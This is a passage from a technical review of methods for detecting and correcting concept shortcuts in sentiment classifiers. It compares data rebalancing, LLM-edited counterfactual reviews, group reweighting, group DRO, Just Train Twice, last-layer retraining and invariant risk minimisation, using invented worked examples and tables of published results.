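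The same design could test a concept if a language model were used to detect it. One edit might turn "the service was a letdown" into "the decor was a letdown", which removes the mention of service but keeps a complaint of similar strength. The replacement topic may have its own skew, so using several would be wise. Another edit could add a neutral mention, such as "service is at the counter", to a review that doesn't mention service. Separate checks would have to confirm that the concept changed and that the overall sentiment did not. The sentiment check is important because a complaint about the decor may lower the star rating less than one about the service.

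Most of the pairs should come from reviews where the classifier's prediction is uncertain, say with a probability between 20% and 80%. If the shifts had a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 pairs would give the average shift to within about 2 points. Repeating the test on several training runs would show whether training on the same data regularly produces the shortcut. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Kocak and colleagues tested their classifiers with edits of this kind.

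### What a word-attribution picture can show

As a different kind of evidence, Kocak and colleagues colour each word of a review by how much it contributed to the prediction. They picked a positive Yelp review at random, "the service was great", and ran it through a classifier based on DistilBERT. "Service" and "great" contributed almost equally to the positive prediction, which they take as a sign that the classifier relies on topic words.

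The contributions are Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The program hides some of the words, adds them back one at a time, and records how much each changes the classifier's output. A word's value is its average change over all the possible orders. Take an invented case with only two words that matter:

| Words shown | Probability of positive |
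|---|---|
| neither | 50% |
| "service" | 50% |
| "great" | 80% |
| both | 90% |

"Service" adds nothing when it comes first and 10 points when it comes second, so its value is the average, 5 points. "Great" adds 30 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its value is 35. "Service" gets some credit because it strengthens the effect of "great", even though on its own it does not push this classifier toward a positive prediction. If neither word changed the output without the other, the two would share the credit equally.

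The picture shows that "service" affected the output for this one sentence, which is a reason to investigate. But one sentence cannot show whether "waiter" and "staff" have the same effect, as they should if the shortcut concerns the concept rather than the word. It also cannot show whether "service" pushes complaints towards "positive", which is where the harm would occur. The direction of the effect is puzzling too, because "service" counted towards a positive label, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that Yelp reviews mentioning service lean negative. Service may lean positive in Kocak and colleagues' training data, but they do not say so.

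Attribution would be more informative if averaged over a few hundred reviews, with equal numbers from each of the four groups. If words about service push the prediction towards "negative" in both praise and complaints, and do so much less in a classifier trained on balanced reviews, the most plausible explanation is that the original classifier relies on a service shortcut.

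## Correcting the training data

If a classifier relies on a concept, one remedy is to change its training reviews and retrain it. Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of changing the reviews: dropping some until the labels within a concept were even, reaching the same balance by adding reviews edited by GPT-3.5, and masking the ten words most closely associated with the concept.

In the invented set of 10,000 reviews, 600 positive and 1,400 negative reviews mention service. One correction is to drop 800 of the negative ones at random. Another is to copy 800 positive reviews that don't mention service and have a language model write a mention into each copy. A third, masking, replaces ten service words with a blank marker wherever they occur.

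| | Total reviews | Positive overall | Service, positive / negative | No service, positive / negative | Skew in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 50% | 600 / 1,400 | 4,400 / 3,600 | −25 |
| 800 dropped | 9,200 | 54% | 600 / 600 | 4,400 / 3,600 | −5 |
| 800 added | 10,800 | 54% | 1,400 / 1,400 | 4,400 / 3,600 | −5 |
| Ten words masked | 10,000 | 50% | 600 / 1,400 | 4,400 / 3,600 | −25 |

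Dropping reviews removes only 8% of the dataset but 40% of the service reviews, while adding reviews keeps every original. Both methods upset the overall balance of labels and leave a skew of 5 points, because 55% of the reviews without service are still positive. Dropping 800 positive reviews from that group as well would remove the remaining skew but leave only 8,400 reviews. Alternatively, the 800 edited reviews could replace their originals, which would give 1,400 reviews of each label with service and 3,600 of each without, or 10,000 in total.

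Masking does not change how many positive and negative reviews discuss each concept. A reader could still tell that 2,000 reviews discuss service, 70% of them negative, and the classifier loses only ten of the words that express it. Zhou and colleagues chose those words by pointwise mutual information, which does not favour common words. Since a fifth of the invented reviews mention service, any word that occurs only in those reviews scores log 5, whether it occurs three times or 300. In the shoe reviews, the ten words for size included "9m", "8w" and "7-75" but not "size". The ten for style included "stylish" and "frumpy", which express opinions, so masking them also hides legitimate evidence of sentiment. The blank marker could itself become a clue, since it appears mostly in reviews that mention the concept.

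### Results for DistilBERT and LLaMA2

Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT on each corrected dataset for eight concepts. The table gives Bias@C in points, which is positive when the concept's presence pushes predictions towards "positive":

| Concept | Lean in the data | Original | Dropped | Added | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes: size | negative | 2.11 | 2.25 | 1.20 | 1.88 |
| Shoes: color | positive | 1.38 | 2.54 | 2.06 | 5.94 |
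| Shoes: style | positive | 11.56 | 9.79 | 9.16 | 10.29 |
| IMDB: acting | positive | 3.70 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 4.75 |
| IMDB: comedy | positive | 2.51 | −0.37 | −0.32 | 1.08 |
| IMDB: music | positive | 12.07 | 7.71 | 4.05 | 8.28 |
| Yelp: food | positive | 3.42 | −0.88 | 2.86 | 2.02 |
| Yelp: service | negative | 2.44 | 1.57 | 0.39 | 1.02 |

Ignoring signs, the average falls from 4.90 to 3.43 with dropping (the individual scores average 3.39) and to 2.74 with added reviews. Masking averages 4.41. Zhou and colleagues conclude that added reviews work best, and that LLaMA2 shows a similar pattern. The LLaMA2 scores, which cover ten concepts, support this less clearly:

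| Average size of Bias@C | Original | Dropped | Added | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, eight concepts | 4.90 | 3.39 | 2.74 | 4.41 |
| DistilBERT, without music | 3.87 | 2.78 | 2.55 | 3.85 |
| LLaMA2, ten concepts | 4.19 | 3.91 | 2.90 | 2.98 |
| LLaMA2, without music | 4.07 | 3.39 | 2.33 | 3.01 |

For LLaMA2, adding reviews and masking score nearly the same because of music. The music score rose from 5.35 to 8.56 with dropping and to 8.01 with adding, but fell to 2.68 with masking. For DistilBERT, music has the opposite effect and accounts for most of the advantage of adding over dropping. Without music, adding is ahead by only 0.2 points.

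Differences this small could easily be chance. If each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, the difference between two eight-concept averages has a margin of roughly 1.5. DistilBERT's improvement from 4.90 to 2.74 exceeds that, but the gap between adding and dropping does not. Zhou and colleagues also corrected only concepts whose original score was more than 1 point from zero. Some of those scores were probably high by chance, and would have fallen if the researchers had retrained the classifier on the same data. They do not report such a rerun.

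Counting every move towards zero as a success can also mislead. Service leans negative in Yelp, so balancing it should make the classifier more inclined to predict "positive" when a review mentions service, and Bias@C should rise. But with added reviews it fell from 2.44 to 0.39. Across both models, adding reviews brought the score closer to zero in 16 of 18 cases, and dropping reviews did so in 12. The score moved in the expected direction in only 12 cases with added reviews and 11 with dropped reviews. Some of the advantage of adding reviews may therefore come from something other than the better balance.

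Accuracy changed little on average. On reviews with the concept, DistilBERT's average rose from 79.2% to 80.4% when reviews were added and to 79.4% when they were dropped. Dropping data did more harm in smaller datasets. When Zhou and colleagues balanced food in CEBaB by dropping reviews, LLaMA2's accuracy fell by 4.5 points on reviews that mention food and by 5.2 points on the rest. On BoolQ, which is smaller still, dropping data changed DistilBERT's bias score for history from 5.2 to −9.0, a larger bias in the opposite direction.

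### The zoo café

To generate each added review, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five reviews with the concept, five without it, and a review to edit. They instructed the model to inject the concept and "maintain the sentiment level". They also kept the original review in the dataset, so the classifier was trained on the same text with and without the concept under one label. In principle, training on such pairs stops the concept from affecting the classifier's predictions.

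Zhou and colleagues give the example of a negative Yelp review of a zoo, whose writer complains about unclear signs and exhibits on loan. Yelp reviews that mention food lean positive, so balancing them requires more negative reviews that mention food. GPT-3.5 added the sentence "The food options consisted of a small cafe with limited choices." Zhou and colleagues present this as an edit that keeps the sentiment, and the review does stay negative, but the new sentence is itself a mild complaint. The classifier can associate the negative label with "limited choices" and learn nothing about neutral mentions of food. A neutral sentence such as "We ate at the café before the sea lion show" would have been a better test of whether food alone matters.

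A language model asked to preserve sentiment will write in the tone of the rest of the review. If it adds mentions of service to 800 positive reviews, it will probably praise the staff in most of them. The training data then contains more praise for service, which the classifier could already recognise, but few positive reviews that mention service only in passing.

The edits also make GPT-3.5's writing style a clue to the label, because all 800 machine-written sentences are in positive reviews. If GPT-3.5 tends to write "the staff were on hand throughout", for example, that phrase becomes a sign of a positive label. The service reviews that people wrote are still 70% negative, so a classifier that can detect GPT-3.5's style could label the edited reviews positive and still treat mentions of service as a sign of a negative label in the others.

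One way to prevent this is to have the same model also edit 800 negative reviews without mentioning service. It could add a neutral sentence to each about parking, the weather or another topic, varying the topics so that none becomes skewed. Machine-written text would then be evenly split between the labels. Each label would also have 4,400 reviews that don't mention service, which removes the remaining 5-point skew. The set would grow to 11,600 reviews.

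### Checking the edits

An edited review must at least contain the concept and keep its original sentiment. Zhou and colleagues illustrate their edits with the zoo review but report no systematic check of the others. In their causal test, Ravuru and Srivastava had an independent model confirm that each edit preserved the meaning, and they gave the editing model its failed attempts when it retried. Román Jaimes (2025) applied a stricter check in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. A panel of judges that included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each edit for the intended change, natural wording and the correct label. Any edit they disagreed on was removed.

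Neither check would necessarily catch the zoo sentence, because the review as a whole has the right label, so the inserted sentence also needs its own label. If people who see only the new sentences can guess the reviews' labels much more than half the time, the edits are adding opinions along with the topic.

To find stock phrases, one can compare how often each phrase occurs under each label. Román Jaimes proposes a score for this, called LF-LMI:

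LF-LMI(w, l) = log count(w, l) × log [ P(l | w) / P(l) ]

Here count(w, l) is the number of times phrase w occurs with label l, P(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that have that label, and P(l) is the label's share overall. In the set of 10,800 reviews, a phrase that occurs in 200 edited positive reviews and nowhere else scores about 3.3 for "positive". A phrase that occurs in 1,000 reviews, 600 of them positive, scores about 0.7. The logarithm of the count keeps very common phrases from dominating the list. The phrases to remove are those that score high and became common only after the edits.

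A person should still read a sample of the edits. Reading 200 edits at a minute each takes more than three hours, which is likely to cost more than generating them. At the prices Zhou and colleagues paid, generating 800 edits of reviews averaging 150 tokens would cost a little over $2.

### Rewriting without naming a concept

All three corrections require someone to choose a concept first. Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024), in *RAZOR*, tried to avoid this by rewriting whichever texts look most unlike those with the other label. RAZOR represents a text d by a list of numbers, g(d), that reflects which words are distinctive and where they occur. It then calculates a shortcut score:

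γ(d) = 1 − average of cos(g(d), g(d′)) over all texts d′ with a different label

The cosine is high when two texts have similar patterns, so a high γ means that a text's surface pattern is typical of its own label. GPT-3.5 writes several new versions of each high-scoring text, and a separate GPT-3.5 session checks that they keep the label. The version with the lowest score replaces the original, so the dataset stays the same size. The procedure then repeats.

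Yang and colleagues tested RAZOR on fact-checking and on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the fact-checking data, "not" and "no" were associated with false claims, and RAZOR's rewriting reduced the number of these words by 36%. BERT's accuracy on a test set without that association rose from 64.1% to 66.7%, a gain not much larger than the variation between runs. They report no tests on reviews in their main results.

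RAZOR is not well suited to concept shortcuts, because its score depends on particular words and their positions. Replacing "waiter" with "server" in a complaint could lower the score without changing the topic or label.

*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) changes a review's sentiment while keeping much of the rest. GPT-4o mini first breaks the review into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. Five classifiers each pick out the five words that most affect their prediction. Words that most of the classifiers pick count as real evidence of sentiment, and words that only a few pick count as possible shortcuts. GPT-4o mini changes the statements that contain real evidence so that the label flips, and keeps those that contain possible shortcuts. The program shuffles the remaining statements, deletes a few, and swaps gendered words. GPT-4o mini then turns the result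 back into prose, which is added to the training set with the opposite label.

On ordinary IMDB reviews, CoBA raised BERT's accuracy from 91.5% to 95.4%. On IMDB reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 87.2%, slightly above the 86.1% achieved by AutoCAD, an earlier method that fills in blanks to flip a label. When Jin and colleagues trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, AUROC rose from 61.2% to 74.0%. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive review above a random negative one.

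The jump from 52.3% may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the starting point is surprisingly low. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested RoBERTa-large on reviews from the same human-edited collection, and it reached 92.3% after ordinary training without any edited reviews. RoBERTa-large is a stronger model than the BERT that Jin and colleagues used, but that alone may not account for the 40-point difference.

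Much of CoBA's gain may come from more varied text rather than from breaking shortcuts. When Jin and colleagues rebuilt the reviews from their statements without changing the statements, accuracy on IMDB was already 94.9%. AugGPT, which only paraphrases each review and keeps its label, reached 71.6% in the Yelp test. In a similar test on short film-review excerpts, it scored within 0.2 points of CoBA.

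One review in CoBA's published examples complains that a film's timeline is "screwed up" and that a character's behaviour has no motive, and calls the film "not great". The rewrite, meant to be positive, keeps both complaints but calls the film great and "definitely worth the watch". Jin and colleagues keep such phrases deliberately, so that the classifier relies on the overall verdict. But a complaint about the plot is also evidence of sentiment, and enough rewrites like this could teach a classifier to discount it. Jin and colleagues leave concept bias to future work, so CoBA, like RAZOR, has not yet been shown to remove a concept shortcut.

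### When edited data does not help

Flipping a review's sentiment while keeping its topic should break a concept shortcut, because the topic then appears equally often with both labels. By the same reasoning, anything else the edit leaves unchanged also stops predicting the label, even if it is real evidence of sentiment. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) demonstrates this with a linear model whose inputs are two real clues and a spurious one. If the edits reverse both real clues, the model gives no weight to the spurious one, but if they reverse only one, it also gives no weight to the other real clue. When the edited clue carries too little of the real signal, the model performs worse than one trained without edits.

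An editor rushing to reverse a review's sentiment might change "terrible" to "wonderful" but leave "we asked for a refund" unchanged. Enough such edits would teach a classifier that asking for a refund is unrelated to sentiment.

Joshi and He found the same problem in a natural language inference dataset that crowdworkers had edited. RoBERTa trained on edits that only inserted words was 79.3% accurate on new edits of that type but 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. When trained on the same amount of ordinary data, it was 69.3% accurate on the negation edits. Training on more types of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset, even with the total number of examples fixed. Edited data helped only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, and ordinary data was better in larger sets.

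The edits also strengthened an existing shortcut. Crowdworkers often created contradictions by adding a negation, which made negation an even better predictor of the contradiction label. On test examples where negation pointed to the wrong answer, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data. As with the machine-written praise for service, correcting for one clue created or strengthened another.

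*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020), an earlier study of the same task, was also discouraging. Adding edited examples helped on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. Any test of edited reviews therefore needs an equally large set of ordinary reviews for comparison. Zhou and colleagues compared their enlarged datasets with the smaller originals, so their results do not separate the effect of better balance from that of more text.

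The results that Bae and colleagues report on sentiment are more mixed. They trained RoBERTa-large on IMDB reviews with and without human edits that reversed the sentiment, and also tried EDA, which makes random changes such as swapping words or inserting synonyms and keeps the label:

| Test set | No added data | Human edits | Random word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original reviews | 94.1% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
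| IMDB, edited reviews | 92.3% | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 94.9% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Short film-review excerpts | 79.4% | 88.7% | 89.7% |
| Tweets | 73.0% | 80.7% | 81.2% |

Human edits greatly improved accuracy on short texts but lowered it by 2.7 points on Yelp. Random word changes did at least as well as human edits on every test set except the edited reviews, where human edits had an advantage because they resembled the test data.

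How the classifier uses the edits also matters. Bae and colleagues had GPT-4o mini flip the reviews and trained the classifier to place each original far from its flipped version and close to a copy with unimportant words blanked out. Accuracy on the datasets other than IMDB averaged 92.2% with this method, compared with 89.6% when they just added the flipped reviews. Román Jaimes, again working with natural language inference, mixed the edits with an equal number of original examples and drew a new random sample of originals for each pass through the data. The share of original-and-edited pairs in which the model got both examples right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on the ordinary test set fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%.

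### Cost and overlapping concepts

Dropping examples is the cheapest correction once the concept labels exist, and it introduces no new text. It suits a large dataset with a mild skew. Adding examples suits a small dataset or a severe skew, where dropping would leave too few, but someone has to check the edits. Zhou and colleagues spent about $300 on API calls for their entire study, including the concept labels, the prompt experiments and early trials. Jin and colleagues estimate that processing IMDB with CoBA costs about $2, but their figure of $0.0005 per review for the first step implies $12.50 for all 25,000 training reviews. That is still cheap, though CoBA also requires five trained classifiers. RAZOR needs several rewrites and checks for each text it selects, over repeated rounds.

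Methods that don't require naming a concept have an advantage when nobody knows what the shortcuts are. Adversarial filtering, a simpler method of this kind, drops the examples that are easy for a model. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that it leads to an arms race, because stronger models find subtler patterns in what remains. The first models tested on SWAG, a filtered set of questions about everyday situations, got 59% right, and BERT soon reached 86%. Filtering also removes examples that are easy for good reasons, such as a review that plainly calls the food delicious.

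Balancing several concepts at once is not simple, even after they have been named. Zhou and colleagues made a separate dataset and trained a separate classifier for each concept, so they never had to balance food and service together. Suppose 2,400 positive and 1,600 negative reviews in the invented set mention food, giving it a skew of about 17 points. If someone drops 800 negative service reviews and half of them also mention food, the food skew grows to about 20 points. Adding reviews can also increase the food skew, because favourable reviews that don't mention service may be mostly about food.

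Balancing the labels within every combination of concepts would solve this, but the number of combinations doubles with each new concept. Three concepts make 8 combinations, or 16 groups once each is divided by label. Ten concepts make 2,048 groups, so the 10,000 reviews would average fewer than five per group. Many groups would be empty, and filling them would require reviews that cover topics customers seldom write about together.

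Flipping every review avoids the problem in principle. If each of the 10,000 reviews gains a counterpart with the same topics and the opposite sentiment, service appears in 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative reviews. Food and every combination of food and service are also balanced, and nobody has to identify the topics first. This works only if the rewrites keep all the topics, which CoBA's random deletions do not guarantee, and change enough of the real evidence to avoid the failure that Joshi and He describe.

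## Training with group or environment labels

A researcher can also leave the reviews as they are and change how the classifier learns from them. Ordinary training weights every review equally, so the 600 positive service reviews in the invented set of 10,000 account for only 6% of the terms in the average loss. Most of the methods below give such reviews more influence. These methods differ mainly in how they find the reviews, and therefore in which labels they need.

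### Weighting the groups equally

The simplest method gives every group the same total weight. If there are N reviews and G groups, and group g has n_g reviews, each review in that group gets the weight

w_g = N / (G × n_g)

Training then minimises the weighted average loss

L(W) = (1/N) Σᵢ w_g(i) ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; W))

where g(i) is the group of review i. Each of the four groups in the example has a total weight of 2,500:

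| Group | Reviews | Equal group weights | Milder weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, positive | 600 | 4.17 | 1.67 |
| Service, negative | 1,400 | 1.79 | 0.71 |
| No service, positive | 4,400 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| No service, negative | 3,600 | 0.69 | 1.11 |

Equal group weights split both service reviews and other reviews evenly between the labels, so the mention of service alone does not help a classifier predict the label. But they raise service reviews from a fifth of the dataset to half the total weight. The milder weights in the last column also remove the skew, but keep service reviews at a fifth of the total. These weights equal P(c) P(y) / P(c, y), the inverse of the ratio used earlier to calculate mutual information.

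Uneven weights make training noisier. An average using the equal group weights is about as noisy as one from 5,500 equally weighted reviews, compared with 9,600 for the milder weights. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) derives a third set of weights that balances the concept within each label and keeps the overall label mix. It matches the equal group weights here because half the reviews are positive.

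### Minimising the worst group's loss

Fixed weights take no account of how hard each group is to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest average loss:

minimise over W: max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; W))

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a training procedure that takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training:

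1. Give each group a weight q_g. The weights start equal and add up to 1.
2. Draw a review, calculate its loss ℓ, and multiply its group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size. Rescale the weights so that they still add up to 1.
3. Update the network using the review's gradient multiplied by q_g, then draw the next review.

Suppose positive service reviews have an average loss of 0.5, the other three groups average 0.1, and η is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same for 50 draws from each group, the weight on positive service reviews would rise from 25% to about 71%. In practice, their loss would fall as the network learned from them, and the weight would move to another group.

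Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. Waterbirds shows birds against land or water backgrounds, and CelebA shows celebrities whose hair colour is correlated with their gender. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs in which negation words are correlated with contradiction. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Smallest training group | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
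|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Weighting the groups equally did nearly as well as group DRO on the image datasets, but worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI, the only text dataset. There, fitting the rare group seemed to make the network fit the others less well.

Group DRO helps little once a large network has memorised its training data, because the worst group's training loss is then close to zero and there is almost nothing left to reduce. After long training with the usual settings, group DRO reached 66.4% accuracy on MultiNLI's worst group, against 65.7% for ordinary training. With early stopping, group DRO reached 77.7% and ordinary training 66.0%. A stronger penalty on large weights worked well for the image models but not for BERT, so early stopping is the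 better first choice for a review classifier.

### Using a first model's mistakes

Group DRO needs a concept label for every training review. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by treating a first model's mistakes as a rough guide to the minority groups:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set E.
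3. Train a second model from the start, counting each example in E λ times and every other example once:

L(W) = λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; W)) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; W))

Suppose the first model misclassifies 12% of the positive reviews that mention service and 3% of the negative ones, along with 6% of the positive reviews that don't mention service and 7% of the negative ones. It then makes 630 errors, of which only 72 are positive service reviews. Counting each error ten times shrinks the weighted skew from −25 to about −12 points, but the errors then make up 40% of the training weight, and many of them would be mixed, ironic or mislabelled reviews.

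The error set identified the worst group better in the image data. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the worst group, which made up about 1% of the training data but 19% of the error set. On MultiNLI, a worst group of similar size made up only 2.2% of the error set. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, about half the gain from group DRO, and average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%.

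Replacing each member of the Waterbirds error set with a random example from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. Just Train Twice therefore seems to work mainly by approximating group weighting, so it should help little when the errors are spread across groups.

The method can also fail when the first model makes too few errors. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that this may happen if that model overfits. Ravuru and Srivastava left the method out of their toxic-comment tests because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the examples. A Yelp classifier that is about 95% accurate could have the same problem unless its first round of training is very short.

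### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), starts from the idea that ordinary training already produces good features of the real signal but gives the spurious ones too much weight. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the classification head, and assemble a small set with equal numbers from each group.
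3. Retrain the head V on the embeddings zᵢ of those M examples, with a penalty on large weights:

minimise over V: (1/M) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, V zᵢ) + λ‖V‖²

The invented set could supply at most 600 reviews per group, or 2,400 in all. It is better to use reviews that the network was not trained on in the first step, since it may have memorised the exceptions. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) uses separate parts of the training data for the features and the classification layer.

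Ravuru and Srivastava balanced groups of toxic and non-toxic comments using word patterns that UNMASK had found automatically. For each pattern, they formed four groups by whether it was present and whether the comment was toxic, cut the groups to equal size, and then pooled the balanced data across patterns. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%. The two results are effectively tied, since the new one varied by about 1.9 points between runs, but UNMASK required no demographic labels.

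The gain may not carry over to reviews. Only about 11% of the training comments are toxic, and Liu and colleagues note that balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels did about as well as group DRO on the same data. Part of the gain may therefore come from balancing the labels, and the labels in IMDB and Yelp are already balanced.

The best method also depended on the task. For sentence pairs, Ravuru and Srivastava used HANS, a test set on which counting shared words gives wrong answers. The best method on HANS reweighted the groups and trained BERT alongside a small model that saw only the shortcut patterns, to make BERT less likely to learn them. It raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. On toxic comments, the same method reached only 64.7%, well below deep feature reweighting. But deep feature reweighting gave no benefit on HANS, and Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that this is because a new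 head cannot correct for sentence patterns spread across three labels.

They also retrained a sentiment classifier on groups based on IMDB's opinion-word patterns, and its ordinary accuracy barely changed, from 92.1% to 91.9%. This result fits their edits, which had suggested that BERT did not rely on those patterns, but it has no bearing on topic shortcuts.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data. They conclude that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

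Zhou and Zhu combine last-layer retraining with the idea behind Just Train Twice. They first fine-tune BERT with a penalty that makes its embedding dimensions less correlated. They then split the training examples by label and by whether this model classified them correctly, and give the smaller sets more weight. While retraining the last layer, they set each embedding dimension to zero in turn and favour weights that rely on the dimensions that matter most for the correct label.

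This last step cannot identify a shortcut by itself. In most training reviews that mention food, the food signal supports the correct label, so removing it would make the prediction worse, just as removing real evidence would. The method still depends on giving enough weight to the reviews where the shortcut fails.

Its tests include the beer reviews described earlier, with aroma and appearance as planted topics. Yelp reviews rewritten in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, according to their rating, provide a second test. Worst-group accuracies were:

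| Method | Beer, planted topic | Yelp, planted style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Last-layer retraining weighted by the first model's errors | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| Zhou and Zhu's method | 93.0% | 88.7% |

Just Train Twice did not help on the beer data, the closest example here of a concept shortcut. But each result comes from a single training run, so gaps of 2 or 3 points could be chance.

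### Preserving the pretrained neighbourhoods

Retraining the head cannot repair an embedding that fine-tuning has distorted. In the earlier experiment by Chew and colleagues, which tied "book" to positive reviews and "movie" to negative ones, fine-tuning moved "movie" close to words such as "disappointing". They propose keeping the language model near its pretrained state, in which "movie" is still next to "film". One version adds a penalty on changes to the model's weights,

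Σⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

where θⱼ is a weight and θⱼ⁰ its pretrained value. Another penalises the cosine distance between each word's new and original embeddings. The other two freeze the language model, and one of these also trains a short sequence of artificial input vectors, called a prompt.

Chew and colleagues tested RoBERTa on unfiltered reviews containing either word, where the planted pattern no longer held:

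| Training | Filtered test reviews | Unfiltered reviews with "book" or "movie" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Frozen model, new head only | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalty on changed embeddings | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Penalty on changed weights | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Frozen model with a trained prompt | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting, 5% of the unbiased data | 93.6% | 83.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting, all the unbiased data | 93.4% | 88.9% |

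The two best versions beat deep feature reweighting without using any unbiased training reviews. They suit this test well because the planted shortcut involved two words whose meanings had shifted. A food shortcut might not need such a shift. "Steak", "burger" and "salsa" are presumably close together before fine-tuning, and keeping them close would still let the classification head associate all of them with praise.

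### Comparing environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs no concept labels for training. The researcher divides the data into environments, such as different review sites or years, in which the skew differs in strength. Training then looks for features that the classifier can use in the same way everywhere. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the original objective as

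minimise Σₑ Lₑ(w ∘ φ), where w must be the best classifier on φ in every environment e

Here φ turns a review into features, w turns the features into a prediction, and Lₑ is the average loss in environment e. This is too hard to solve directly, so Grunenwald and colleagues use a common approximation:

minimise over f: Σₑ [ Lₑ(f) + λ (dLₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The number w now just scales the classifier's scores f up or down. If scaling them would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative is not zero and the penalty increases.

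Suppose the 2,000 service reviews come equally from two sites, with 20% of them positive on the first and 40% on the second. After ordinary training, a classifier whose only input is whether a review mentions service would give each of these reviews a 30% chance of being positive. A more extreme score would lower the loss on the first site, and a less extreme one would lower it on the second. The squared derivative is about 0.007 on each site, so the penalty adds 0.7 to each site's loss when λ is 100. Giving every service review a 50% chance removes the penalty. The average loss rises from 0.61 to 0.69, but the loss plus penalty per site falls from 1.33 to 0.69, so the classifier learns not to use mentions of service.

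If 30% of service reviews were positive on both sites, the penalty would be zero from the start and the classifier would keep the shortcut. A different problem arises if the sites differ in their overall share of positive reviews, because the same genuine evidence then has a different correct probability on each site. Grunenwald and colleagues therefore kept the labels balanced when they compared the three causal sources of a shortcut. Someone splitting reviews by site should also balance the labels within each site.

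Their IMDB test, described earlier, paired Morgan Freeman with positive reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones. A program found actors' names in the reviews and replaced them at a rate of 5%. The pairing always held in one training environment and held 85% of the time in the other. The strong penalty in the earlier results, λ = 100, raised accuracy by about 10 points on reviews with misleading names and lowered it by about 4 points on unaltered reviews.

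These averages hide a difference between the labels. The table shows how many points of accuracy a misleading name cost on each kind of review, and the accuracy over all three versions of the test reviews (unaltered, matching and misleading):

| Training | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.1 | 15.1 | 73.9% |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 17.9 | 11.4 | 74.5% |
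| IRM, λ = 50 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 73.2% |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 12.4 | −0.1 | 72.6% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 14.8 | −5.1 | 70.4% |

At the strongest penalty, adding Adam Sandler's name to a positive review made the classifier more accurate on it. The penalty had over-corrected for positive reviews but left much of the shortcut in place for negative ones. A moderate penalty looks better here. Checking only the average effect would miss the problem.

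Grunenwald and colleagues froze DistilBERT and trained only a linear head, which helps explain why ordinary training reached just 75.9% even on unaltered reviews. Fully fine-tuned models may respond differently to the penalty. Freezing the model preserved its pretrained neighbourhoods, but the head still learned a strong shortcut from the names under ordinary training, so preserving neighbourhoods is not always enough to prevent shortcuts.

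They built their environments so that the reliability of the names would differ. Natural divisions may work less well. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on sentence pairs in which environments designed to differ in a known bias worked better than text genres, which brought little benefit. Before using IRM on service reviews, it is therefore worth labelling a sample from each site to check that the skew differs.

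### Choosing a method and handling tiny groups

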